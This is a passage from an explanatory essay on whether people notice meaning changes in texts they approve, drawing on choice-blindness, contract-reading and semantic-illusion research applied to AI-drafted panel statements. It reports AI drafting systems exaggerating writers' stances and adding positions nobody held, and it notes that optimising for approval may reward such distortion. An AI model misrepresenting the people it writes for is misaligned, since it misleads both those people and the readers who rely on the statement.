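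The two sides also disagree about the evidence from pupil size. *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015) describes an early version of the Lund group's own study, in which 76 people chose between faces and detected 59% of the swaps. When people detected a swap, their pupils were wider, they responded faster, and they looked less at the face and more at the response options than when they did not detect one. Pärnamets argues that these differences help rule out the idea that people notice every swap and merely decide whether to mention it.

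Pärnamets and colleagues released a later version in 2023, and the two camps describe its results differently. According to Vogel, pupil size hardly differed between undetected swaps and ordinary trials, which "clearly goes against" covert detection. Grassi and colleagues stress that pupils widened on unreported swaps and that people took longer over them than over ordinary trials. Pärnamets and colleagues attributed the widening to mental effort. Both descriptions can be true if the increase was small. A mixture of noticed and unnoticed swaps would produce a small increase, because the average would fall between the values for ordinary trials and detected swaps.

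Brain scans have not settled the question either. Vogel scanned 57 people during a similar task and found more activity in areas associated with monitoring outcomes when people detected a swap, with no such increase when they missed one. Yet when people silently explained choices they had not made, areas associated with checking memories were more active than during ordinary explanations. Vogel interprets this as the brain dealing with a conflict between a true memory and a false belief.

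Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider reach a similar middle position using a brain–computer interface. They found that people continue to monitor their own internal signals during choice blindness, but that the false cue in front of them influences their reports more. On this view, a person can register a mismatch without clearly thinking that the text or picture is wrong. That would explain why pupil measurements, memory tests and spoken reports give such different counts of how many people notice.

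### Different remedies for the same catch rate

People can have similar reasons for staying silent when they sign off a statement. A panel member who sees "together with better bus services" may think that she misremembers what the panel agreed, that the wording reflects what other members wanted, or that the convener changed it for a good reason. In each case, she could notice the difference and still approve the text.

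A member who notices a change and says nothing gives the convener the same approval as one who noticed nothing, but the remedy is different. People who miss a change need help seeing it, for example by comparing the draft with what they agreed, while people who see it and stay silent need an easy way to object. The invented figures below describe two panels whose members read every word and have the same catch rate.

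| Panel | Notices the change | Objects after noticing | Catch rate now | If everyone noticed | If everyone who noticed objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly misses changes | 30% | 90% | 27% | 90% | 30% |
| Mostly stays silent | 90% | 30% | 27% | 30% | 90% |

A convener who picks the wrong remedy raises the catch rate by only three percentage points. The evidence on images suggests that whether people miss a swap or notice it and stay silent depends on how distinct the alternatives are. People had noticed most of the unreported swaps between memorable colour photographs, but a smaller share of those between unfamiliar faces. "Together with" and "but only if" are more like two similar faces than two different photographs, so making it easier to object would probably still leave many subtle changes in framing uncaught.

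## The view that people knowingly accept imperfect wording

A panel member who notices a changed phrase may approve the text anyway because she thinks that it puts the panel's position better than she could, and that one loose phrase is not worth another round of revision. She need not be confused or afraid to speak up. People who sign a joint letter seldom agree with every word of it. If she approves for these reasons, the convener learns that she has weighed the faults she can see against the rest of the text and found them tolerable.

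Someone who knowingly accepts an imperfect draft has to notice the fault, judge how much it matters and decide that the rest of the text makes up for it. Silence alone does not show that anyone did this. In the photograph experiment, most participants who never spoke up assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the procedure, so they had no need to decide whether a picture was good enough. Where people do knowingly accept faults, a low catch rate is less alarming, because they would have objected to a fault they cared about.

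### Endorsement as a measure of success

Deliberation researchers rely on similar reasoning when they count endorsement as success. For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues asked participants how far they personally agreed with each group statement. In the 75 groups that compared the machine with a human mediator, the odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great for the machine's statements. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. In a later virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had.

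One experiment suggests that participants read the statements with some care, although people can also rate a text highly when they have barely read it. In the experiment, 245 people criticised a winning statement and then ranked revised versions. A machine produced the revisions, some with access to the critiques and others without. Participants preferred the revisions that drew on the critiques, so their approval depended partly on whether the text responded to what the group had written. However, a person can recognise her own criticism in a draft and still miss that the draft has dropped a condition.

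At the end of a round, participants also chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view in 66.6% of cases. Yet in 60.3% of cases they reported that their view had not changed. Together, these figures mean that in at least a quarter of cases, participants preferred the group's text despite reporting no change of view. They may have valued clarity over exactness, or thought the text matched their view more closely than it did.

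People can endorse a statement without believing all of it. Tessler and colleagues (2026) define common ground as the propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. Accepting it as a compromise was sensible, but anyone who read the statement as a record of what the participants had said would have been misled.

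### Paragraphs that writers approved

Testing whether people approve wording that misrepresents them is easier when each person speaks only for themselves. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on three political propositions each, drawn from a pool of 100 that included making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory in the UK. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

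One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's full paragraph. The researchers told the writers to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then to choose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were slight. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 15.7%. Convenience probably doesn't explain this preference, since they had already written a paragraph themselves. In just over half the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own text did.

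Another 10,017 people rated both kinds of paragraph without knowing that AI was involved. The main comparison excluded cases in which a writer preferred her own version, so it covered only texts that writers might plausibly have used. With AI, writers seemed more extreme in their political opinions (+4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (+7.8) and slightly less open to changing their minds (−0.8). They also seemed more hopeful and less angry, and readers more often took them for educated, well-paid native speakers of English.

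Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions and found that the impressions were less accurate for the AI-assisted text. This suggests that the AI was not simply correcting clumsy writing that had made people with strong views sound half-hearted. Many writers who thought the AI had captured their opinion better were therefore probably wrong about how the text would come across.

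The distortion was greatest when the model had little to work from. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model was given only a rating, and 4.8 when it was given the full paragraph and told to rewrite it. The smaller figure is the better guide to group statements, because a system drafts those from written opinions. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed among the least confident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed very confident gained 2.6. A confident draft would therefore misrepresent panel members with real doubts the most.

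### Ignorance or trade-off

The researchers also asked the 1,501 writers how acceptable they would find various effects of AI assistance, on a scale where 50 meant ambivalent.

| Effect on readers' impressions | Average shift | Writers' average tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

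Most writers did not want to seem more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that made them seem so. They may have disliked the exaggeration but accepted it for clarity, or they may not have noticed it. Their objections in the questionnaire fit both explanations.

To separate the two, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers. About three-quarters of them had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. Some notices stated that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, others that it tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, and a third kind listed all four effects. Without a notice, writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time. None of the notices reliably changed either figure.

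The researchers conclude that ignorance of the potential for distortion is unlikely to explain why writers prefer AI text. This supports a modest version of the trade-off, in which writers accept a known risk of distortion in return for a text they like, but it does not show that they accept actual distortion. A writer can believe that AI tends to exaggerate and still find nothing exaggerated in the paragraph in front of her, because a general warning does not identify specific phrases. An average shift of 4.5 points, measured from thousands of readers' ratings, may also be too small for one person to notice in one text. And with only 154 to 185 writers receiving each kind of notice, the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points.

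A stricter test would show each writer how readers had judged her two paragraphs, then ask her to choose again. If most still chose the AI version, they would be knowingly accepting the distortion. None of the five studies by Röttger and colleagues included this step.

### The price of a less distorted text

If warnings do not change what people approve, a developer can try changing the drafts instead. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the exaggeration, with 769 more writers and 2,543 readers. The first added 113 words to the model's instructions, which explained the problem and told it to preserve the writer's stance. Writers still seemed 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 without the added text, a difference that was not statistically significant.

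The second method had the model write ten candidate paragraphs and used two prediction models, trained on ratings from the main study, to choose among them. One predicted the stance readers would see in each candidate. The other used the writer's bullet points to predict the stance they would see in her own paragraph. With 50 as the neutral midpoint, the system calculated how much more extreme each candidate would seem:

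δ = |candidate's predicted stance − 50| − |writer's predicted stance − 50|

It then chose the candidate with the lowest w × |δ|. The weight w was 0.688 for candidates that seemed more extreme than the writer and 0.448 for the rest, because more writers had objected to exaggeration than to moderation.

This procedure cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI version 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. Readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find her clear and confident, so choosing less extreme paragraphs also reduced the gains in perceived clarity and confidence by about 27% each.

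The fall in preference shows that writers respond to the qualities of a text, as the trade-off view predicts. But a writer who never noticed the exaggeration would also have liked the new version less, because it was less clear. Either way, the paragraphs that stayed closer to the writers' stance got less approval, so a developer who trains a drafting system to maximise approval may be training it to exaggerate.

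This particular fault is less likely in a statement that has to satisfy people who disagree. Tessler and colleagues reported that 96% of the Habermas Machine's statements fell within the range of their group's opinions on a measure of stance. A compromise can still sound more certain than the people behind it are, which that measure would not show.

### Accepting a fault on other people's behalf

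A person who lets AI exaggerate her opinion bears much of the harm herself, but some of it falls on her readers. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 802 readers received 20p per paragraph and decided how much to give its writer, on the understanding that the sum would triple and the writer could return some of it. They gave 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers. Among 7,996 other readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions 1.41 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did.

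The gains in trust and persuasion were larger, at 2.49p and 2.87 points, for paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most. Where it had changed them least, trust rose by 0.58p and persuasion did not rise significantly. Part of this difference may come from the human paragraphs, since AI altered weak writing most and weak writing persuades few people. Even so, a council officer may give a polished group statement more weight than they would have given the members' own words.

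In a group, imperfect wording also harms some signatories more than others. Suppose the congestion-charge panel has to choose between a version that begins "We support" and one that begins "Most of us support". The nine conditional supporters may prefer the first because it is crisper, and its inaccuracy harms only the three opponents. If the panel votes, it adopts the first version by nine to three. Those nine approvals are good evidence of what the supporters will tolerate, but no evidence of how much the error matters to the opponents.

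Majorities do not always sacrifice the minority in this way. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the first drafts did, and participants usually preferred them. But unlike the writers in Röttger's experiments, a panel member usually cannot edit the text or submit her own paragraph instead, and rejecting the draft may force everyone else through another round. She may therefore approve a statement she would not have chosen to represent only her.

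### Objections to endorsement as evidence of good deliberation

Critics of the Habermas Machine have questioned whether endorsement measures the right thing, even when participants give it carefully. The Noema magazine essay *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that the machine's designers set out to produce agreement and then judged the deliberation by how much agreement it produced. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design does not allow a group to conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. In deliberative theory, people form and test their preferences by arguing with one another. The machine instead collects each person's preferences separately and searches for the text that best satisfies them.

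Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe common ground more broadly. A statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and participants may accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they disagree with its content. This answers much of the complaint about forced agreement, but it makes endorsement a weaker check on wording, since members who approve because they think the process was fair are not vouching for the text.

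Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another. Without such relationships, he argues, the machine may produce a compromise in wording that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved and creates an "illusion of consensus". Tessler and colleagues reply that whether a good proposal requires such relationships is still an open empirical question. They also point to surveys in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. The surveys suggest that open pressure was rare, but participants could not have reported changes in the text that they did not notice.

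The objection most relevant to sign-off is about trust in the machine. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have rated the process well because they thought it was objective, possibly because they misunderstood its design. Sætra similarly warns that people may examine a statement less critically if they believe AI is neutral. Such trust cannot explain why participants preferred revisions that used their critiques, because a machine also wrote the statements they were compared with. But it could still raise approval of every statement the machine produces, including faulty ones.

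One response is to keep endorsement but stop relying on it alone. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes choosing the candidate statement with the highest value of

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Here, coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure rises when the statement omits important critiques. The four weights set how much approval the system will give up for better representation. Under the proposal, facilitators and participants' representatives would agree limits on these weights before the deliberation begins. Coverage, diversity and erasure all rely on text similarity, so they should detect the loss of the three opponents' objections but, like the Habermas Machine's measure of stance, could miss a dropped condition.

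## Whether people read what they approve

A panel member has to read a statement before she can miss a change in its meaning, notice the change and stay silent, or knowingly tolerate it. Studies of contracts and consent forms suggest that many people approve texts without reading them. These studies are relevant to the first term in the catch rate, the probability that a member reads the statement at all.

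### Terms that nobody would accept

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could agree to the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Another let NameDrop share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. 93% of the students agreed to the terms, and Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses.

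The same researchers repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, this time with a clause that claimed one of the user's kidneys. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports that 77.6% skipped the privacy policy. Only four people mentioned the kidney when asked to describe any concerns about the policies.

Not mentioning a clause is weak evidence of having missed it. Of the 500 participants, 83 rejected the terms, and some of them may have seen the clause without naming it. Others may have seen it and thought it was a joke, since they believed they were reviewing a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards. The reading times are stronger evidence, because 72% of participants spent a minute or less on the 4,741-word terms.

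The same people described their habits very differently in another part of the survey, where they said they had spent about 12 to 16 minutes reading each policy when they joined platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. A convener should therefore not rely much on panel members' saying they have read the statement.

### Software licences and a children's app

Shoppers spending their own money read no more than the students did. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. In an earlier working paper covering 66 companies, Bakos and colleagues found that someone opened a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. In half of those 55 visits, the shopper spent 29 seconds or less on the licence, although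 the average licence had 2,277 words.

The working paper left out companies that made buyers agree to the licence at checkout, so its figures show how rarely people look for a licence, not how often they ignore one already on the screen. But Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were equally likely to buy however one-sided the terms were.

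A recent experiment resembles sign-off more closely because everyone had to go through the text. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 American parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, some with highlighting, plain-language explanations or forced delays, and then answered six questions about it. In the plainest design, parents had to scroll through about 1,200 words before they could continue. Half of the parents who saw this design took 10 seconds or less, and only 17.4% answered at least five questions correctly. Across all six designs, only 13 parents disagreed with the statement that they had fully read the policy.

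Three of the designs let parents consent whatever their score. Of those who scored below five, 97.3% consented, compared with 96.9% of those who scored five or six. Ma and colleagues conclude that agreement is weak evidence of understanding. The result supports this a little less strongly than it appears to, because these parents saw the correct answers before they decided, and no real child's data was at stake.

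### Consent forms

People who join a medical study have more reason to read what they sign. *Interactive Informed Consent* (Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues, 2013) summarises three studies that observed whether they do. Baren and colleagues observed 1,312 people in an emergency department who had agreed to take part in a survey on partner violence. Only about half read the two-page consent form at all, and most of those spent less than a minute on it. McNutt and colleagues found that more than half of the women they observed read their forms in 30 seconds or less. Lee and colleagues found that 73 people spent an average of two minutes on a 1,300-word form, and about half were then unaware of two or more of the risks.

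In the first two studies, a research assistant had already explained the project aloud, which made skipping the form less reckless. A panel member who has sat through the whole discussion is in a similar position. She may feel that she already knows what is in the statement, but if she skips it, she could miss something the drafting system has changed.

Reading for longer does not guarantee that people remember more. Rowbotham and colleagues asked patients and research professionals to imagine that they had cancer and were considering a study. Those who received a paper form knew that a test would follow, and they spent an average of 13.2 minutes on it. The next day, the patients in this group answered 58% of the questions correctly, and the professionals did no better. Time spent on the form was not significantly related to scores.

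People pay even less attention to online forms. *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate* reports that 38 people spent an average of 26 seconds on forms of about 500 words. In the main experiment, 36.7% of participants whose form described an open data policy remembered reading about it, as did 34% of those whose form never mentioned one. If panel members remember their statement this badly, a convener can't find out later what they thought they were approving.

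Cancer patients report reading more. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* describes two surveys in which only 7.3% and 11.5% said they had not read the consent form at all. These figures are self-reported, so the true shares are probably higher, but it would make sense for patients to read more closely when their treatment depends on it.

### The least time a full reading can take

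A convener who records how long each member had the statement open can rule out some approvals. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a review of 190 studies that puts adult reading speed for nonfiction at 175 to 300 words per minute. At the top of that range, a person reads five words a second, so

minimum reading time in seconds = number of words ÷ 5

The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words, which take about 25 seconds to read at 300 words per minute. A member who approves one after eight seconds has had time to read about 40 words at that speed. Some people read faster, so a cautious convener could allow one second for every ten words and question only approvals that took less than 13 seconds.

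The table applies the same rule to the texts above. It also includes an experiment by Steinfeld, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, in which people spent close to a minute on a 451-word policy placed directly in front of them.

| Text | Words | Minimum time | Time people spent | Most they could have read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NameDrop privacy policy (older adults who opened it) | 7,727 | 26 min | 24 s (median) | 2% |
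| NameDrop terms of service (older adults) | 4,741 | 16 min | 32 s (median) | 3% |
| Software licence | 2,277 | 8 min | 29 s (median) | 6% |
| Consent form in Lee's study | 1,300 | 4 min | 2 min (average) | 46% |
| Children's app policy, plain design | about 1,200 | 4 min | 10 s (median) | 4% |
| Online consent form | 481–554 | 96–111 s | 26 s (average) | 23–27% |
| Steinfeld's policy | 451 | 90 s | about 60 s | 67% |

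People could have read a larger share of the shorter texts, although the children's app is an exception and the studies differ in much besides length. The averages also overstate how much a typical person could have read, because a few slow readers raise them. Someone who reads two-thirds of a text can still miss an altered sentence in the other third.

An approval that comes too fast can't have followed a full reading, but a slow one doesn't prove that the person read the text, since they may have left the page open while doing something else. The rule is also useless for very short texts. The panel's 14-word sentence about the congestion charge takes less than three seconds to read, hardly longer than it takes to find the button.

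### Why skipping the text can be sensible

Most people who skip a contract lose nothing by it, so laziness may not be the only reason they don't read. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (Kang and McCosker, 2026) found that the terms of 13 platforms ran from about 2,000 to 7,400 words, or roughly 9 to 31 minutes of silent reading. *Reading between the lines* (Applied Social Media Lab, Harvard, 2026) quotes a 2008 estimate that an American would need about 40 minutes a day to read the privacy policy of every website she visited.

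Reading the terms also gives a user no power to change them. Platforms revise their terms unilaterally and often. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes a collection of 861 terms of use from 50 platforms, or about 17 versions per platform. A user who dislikes the latest version can only accept it or leave.

Suppose a shopper values her time at $15 an hour. Reading an average software licence takes her eight minutes, or $2 of her time. If reading has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving her $100 by revealing a costly clause, her expected gain is 10 cents. The figures for her time and the clause are invented, but under them the clause would have to be 20 times as likely, or 20 times as costly, for reading to break even.

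Plaut and Bartlett (2011), in *Blind Consent?*, surveyed 182 students, most of whom said they did not read online agreements. Their most common reasons were that the agreements are too long, all say the same thing, leave no choice, and are unimportant or irrelevant, and that the companies are generally reputable. When the researchers set up a simulated music website that contradicted some of these beliefs, more people read the agreement. A shorter agreement also improved understanding and led more people to reject the terms, so at least some of the people who accepted without reading would have objected if they had known what the terms said.

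Shortening a text does not always get people to read it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, 53.2% of people given the short form said they had read at least half of it, compared with 46.6% for the standard form, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some users of a consent app described in *Developing a digital informed consent app* skipped much of a three-minute video because they found it too long.

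### How a group statement differs from a contract

Most of the reasons people leave contracts unread are weaker for a group statement. It may take half a minute to read. It concerns a question a panel member has just spent an hour or an evening discussing, and it is presented as expressing her view. If the convener is willing to revise it, her objection can change the wording. Contract studies therefore probably overstate how many panel members would approve a statement unread. In the experiments with AI-written drafts, the Habermas Machine's participants evidently read some of the text, but some of Wu's annotators may have barely looked at theirs.

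A panel can also catch a change when a few members don't read the text. The invented figures used earlier assume that a member who reads it notices the change half the time and, after noticing, speaks up half the time.

| Chance that each member reads the text | At least one objection, if all 12 can notice | At least one objection, if only the three opponents can notice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 49% |
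| 50% | 80% | 33% |
| 5% | 14% | 4% |

Some legal scholars have argued that a minority of careful readers protects all other buyers, because companies want to keep the careful readers' custom. Software buyers lack this protection. Bakos and colleagues estimated that the minority would have to be about 200 times larger than the one they observed before offering good terms became profitable for the seller. In a panel, a single reader can be enough if the convener acts on one objection. But each member may leave the reading to the other 11, a free-rider problem that legal scholars also describe among shoppers. The table's figures would then be too optimistic, because they were calculated as if members acted independently.

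Approving a statement can also come to resemble signing a contract. A citizens' assembly may have to approve a full report of 10,000 words, which takes at least 33 minutes to read at a normal speed of up to 300 words a minute. If the chair allows ten minutes at the end of the last session, members can read at most 3,000 words at that speed. Members also have good reason to stop reading if the convener has ignored earlier comments, since they have learned that objecting changes nothing.

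Repeated approval has a similar effect, though there is less evidence for it. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a study of the terms that AI companies set for their chatbots, says users are likely to leave updates unread too, but does not measure this. Vogel's finding that people report fewer swaps after a run of ordinary trials is also consistent with this effect. By the third draft, a panel member may check only the sentence she complained about, even though the drafting system has rewritten the ones she approved the first time.

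## Which changes of meaning readers miss

A panel member can read every word of a statement and still miss a change in its meaning. Psychologists study this with questions that contain a wrong word. The best-known one asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People usually answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. This is a semantic illusion, a failure to notice a wrong word that fits the general sense of a sentence, despite knowing the right one.

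Erickson and Mattson introduced the Moses question in 1981. They warned participants that some questions would contain wrong names, had them read the questions aloud and checked afterwards that they knew the right name. Bohan (2007), in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, reports that people still missed the error 81% of the time. When the question named Nixon instead of Moses, almost everyone noticed.

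### Why people miss the wrong word

People seem to read the wrong word and still miss the error, since Erickson and Mattson's participants had just said it aloud. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes an experiment by Reder and Kusbit (1991) that timed reading word by word. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed it than when they caught it. In an eye-tracking study that Bohan reviews, Daneman, Lennertz and Hannon (2006) found that people who noticed an error went back to it and looked at it for longer, while people who missed one read it like any ordinary phrase. A convener who only checks that members spent long enough on a statement would not find these mistakes.

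Reder and Kusbit's results support the view that people do not notice altered statements, at least when the wrong word is close to the right one and nobody has a personal stake in the answer. People could instead notice a wrong name and politely answer the question that was obviously meant, much as a participant in a choice-blindness experiment might go along with a swapped photograph. Reder and Kusbit told some people to ignore wrong words and others to report them. If people notice the errors anyway, reporting them should be the easier task, but those who had to report them were slower and made more mistakes.

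Reder and her colleagues favour an explanation called partial matching. People seldom hear a fact in the exact words they learned it in, so they have to tolerate small differences. On this account, readers compare some of a word's features with what they remember and accept the word if enough features match. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament leaders who received messages from God, while Nixon has neither feature.

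To test this, Kamas and colleagues put another question just before the one with the wrong word. After an unrelated question, people caught 58% of the errors. A question about something the two names had in common, such as which religions study the story of Moses, made no difference (59%). A question about a difference between them, such as which sea Moses parted, raised this to 70%. By analogy, a panel that has just discussed whether the buses must come first should be better at catching "together with" than one that has discussed buses in general.

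Another explanation is shallow processing, in which readers work out a sentence's meaning only as far as the task requires. Barton and Sanford (1993) told people about a plane that crashed on the border between France and Spain, then asked where the survivors should be buried. Only 33% noticed that survivors are alive, compared with 80% when the story was about a bicycle crash. Barton and Sanford argue that readers first check whether a word suits the situation, and examine its meaning closely only if it doesn't or if the sentence draws attention to it. "Survivors" suits a plane crash so well that readers give it little thought. In another of their experiments, the share who noticed fell from 66% to 23% when the question asked about the "surviving dead", a phrase that contradicts itself but suits the disaster even better.

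Partial matching explains a missed error as a failure to compare the word properly with memory, while shallow processing explains it as a failure to work out the word's meaning fully in the first place. The difference matters little to a convener, because both explanations predict that readers will miss a wrong word if it belongs to the topic. Sometimes a shared surname is enough for them to miss it. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon.

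### Close meanings and emphasised words

Sturt, Sanford, Stewart and Dawydiak (2004) measured how much of a word's meaning readers retain. Participants read a short text twice, with a brief gap, and reported any word that had changed. In one text, about friends drinking in a pub, the key sentence emphasised either the drink ("What Jamie really liked was the cider") or the person ("It was Jamie who really liked the cider"). On the second reading, "cider" had changed to either "beer" or a word further away in meaning.

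In a second experiment, the key sentence stayed the same, and the sentence before it directed the reader's attention. Participants read that everybody was wondering either which man had got into trouble or what was going on that night, and then that the man with the hat was arrested. The word "hat" later became "cap" or "dog".

According to Bohan, people in both experiments noticed distant changes in meaning more often than close ones, and changes to emphasised words more often than changes to other words. Emphasis helped most with the close changes. To explain this, Sturt and colleagues propose that readers store unemphasised words in less detail. A reader who remembers only that the man had something on his head would notice a change to "dog" but not to "cap".

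People miss many small changes even when their only task is to find them. Koh, Sanford, Clifton and Dawydiak used the same method with stories about a couple in a restaurant, changing "they" to "he" or "she". Readers caught 44% of the changes when it mattered who had acted, as with enjoying the food, and 38.7% when one person could have acted for both, as with asking for a table.

Emphasis also helps people catch false statements. Brédart and Modolo (1988) compared "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" with a sentence that emphasised the number of animals. Brédart and Docquier (1989) put either the wrong name or another word in underlined capitals. *Evaluating information for truthfulness* (Baker and Wagner, 1987) varied emphasis by placing the error either in the main clause or in a subordinate clause between commas.

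| Experiment | Errors caught with emphasis | Errors caught without emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Brédart and Modolo, sentence structure | 90.8% | 65.9% |
| Brédart and Docquier, underlined capitals | 86.5% | 68.3% |
| Kamas and colleagues, capitals (two experiments) | 62% and 66% | 48% and 53% |
| Baker and Wagner, spoken sentences | 89% | 81% |
| Baker and Wagner, written paragraphs | 80% | 69% |

Some of these gains come from a greater willingness to object. When Kamas and colleagues put words in capitals in questions that contained no error, the share that people wrongly rejected rose from 4% to 9% in one experiment and from 4% to 6% in the other. People also became somewhat better at telling wrong questions from right ones. Brédart and Modolo's study had no correct versions of the key sentences for comparison, so it cannot separate the two effects.

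The results for written paragraphs are the most relevant to statements with a changed condition. Baker and Wagner gave 33 students short texts to read at their own pace and told them to underline anything false. One text included the claim that hieroglyphics are usually associated with the Russians, either as the main point of a sentence or as an aside. Students caught fewer errors in the asides. When "and" joined the same two claims, so that neither was subordinate, their order made no difference to the share of errors students caught (78% and 79%).

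In 92% of cases, students who had seen errors in asides could afterwards pick out what the text had stated. They had evidently taken in the asides, but hadn't checked them as carefully against what they knew.

### Errors in longer texts

Most of these experiments rely on general knowledge that people learned long ago, whereas a panel member has to compare a draft with something the group agreed earlier the same evening. *The Moses Illusion in reading comprehension* (Cook, 2000) comes closer to this by testing passages that first mentioned one thing and later referred to it with the wrong word. Reading times indicated that people missed the mismatch more often when the wrong word shared many features with the right one. Readers also seemed to have easier access to their general knowledge of how the two words were related than to their memory of the passage. A member may likewise remember that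 the panel linked the charge to the buses but not how.

Bohan tested errors that confuse one group in a story with another, which are closer to the mistakes a drafting system might make. One story described nurses threatening to strike over low pay, then asked about a pay settlement for all "patients". Eight of 15 readers found the error. Another described terrorists forcing a plane to land, then asked whether the authorities should meet the demands of the "hostages". Only four of 15 found that error, although by then all of them had been asked to look for errors.

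How many errors readers catch depends heavily on their main task. In a further experiment, 60 students answered questions about short news items and, as a secondary task, reported any odd wording. They caught 10% of the errors, then another 25.5% when they reread the items specifically to find errors. A panel member who is mainly deciding whether she likes a statement is probably closer to the students on their first reading. Errors were also harder to catch when students had more to keep in mind before reaching the wrong word. They caught 31% of the errors in total when a piece of extra information came before the wrong word, compared with 40% when the same information came after it.

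Other mistakes in a text can also distract readers from its meaning. In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) put a typo in Moses-illusion questions or left out a word, and their results suggest that this distracted people from the error in meaning. They found no clear evidence that noticing the typo or missing word made people read more deeply. A member who has corrected a misspelling may therefore wrongly feel that she has also checked what the text says.

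### First answers and second looks

*Moses illusions, fast and slow* (2025) examined whether people catch such errors by thinking harder. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys gave 100 people 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong word, and told them that some questions would be impossible to answer. Participants first had to respond within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left little capacity for reflection. They then saw the question again with no time limit.

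People correctly rejected 20.4% of the faulty questions on the first attempt and 35.9% on the second. Time to think therefore helped, but in nearly half of the cases where people ended up with the right answer, they had already given it the first time. On 63% of the faulty questions, people were wrong both times. A second experiment, with a shorter deadline and a harder memory task, gave similar results (13.3% and 34.4%).

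The quick successes fit with other evidence that readers do some checking automatically. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann argue in *You don't have to believe everything you read* that people can quickly and efficiently check information against what they know. This need not conflict with shallow processing, since a quick check can detect that Nixon has replaced Noah and still miss the same change when the name is Moses.

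Many people who missed an error seemed to sense that something was wrong. In the first experiment, their average confidence in these quick answers was 72%, compared with 90% for correct answers to ordinary questions. Beucler and colleagues did not test what each participant knew, so part of the gap may come from people who were unsure of the facts. Even so, the lower confidence resembles the vague sense of error that Marchant and colleagues proposed to explain choice blindness. A panel member might have the same kind of doubt and still click "approve".

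An exploratory analysis found that people doubted their wrong answers least on the questions that fooled the most people. A third experiment varied how close the wrong word was to the right one, for example by using Goliath instead of Moses. Closeness again tended to determine both how often people caught the error on the first attempt and how much they doubted a wrong answer.

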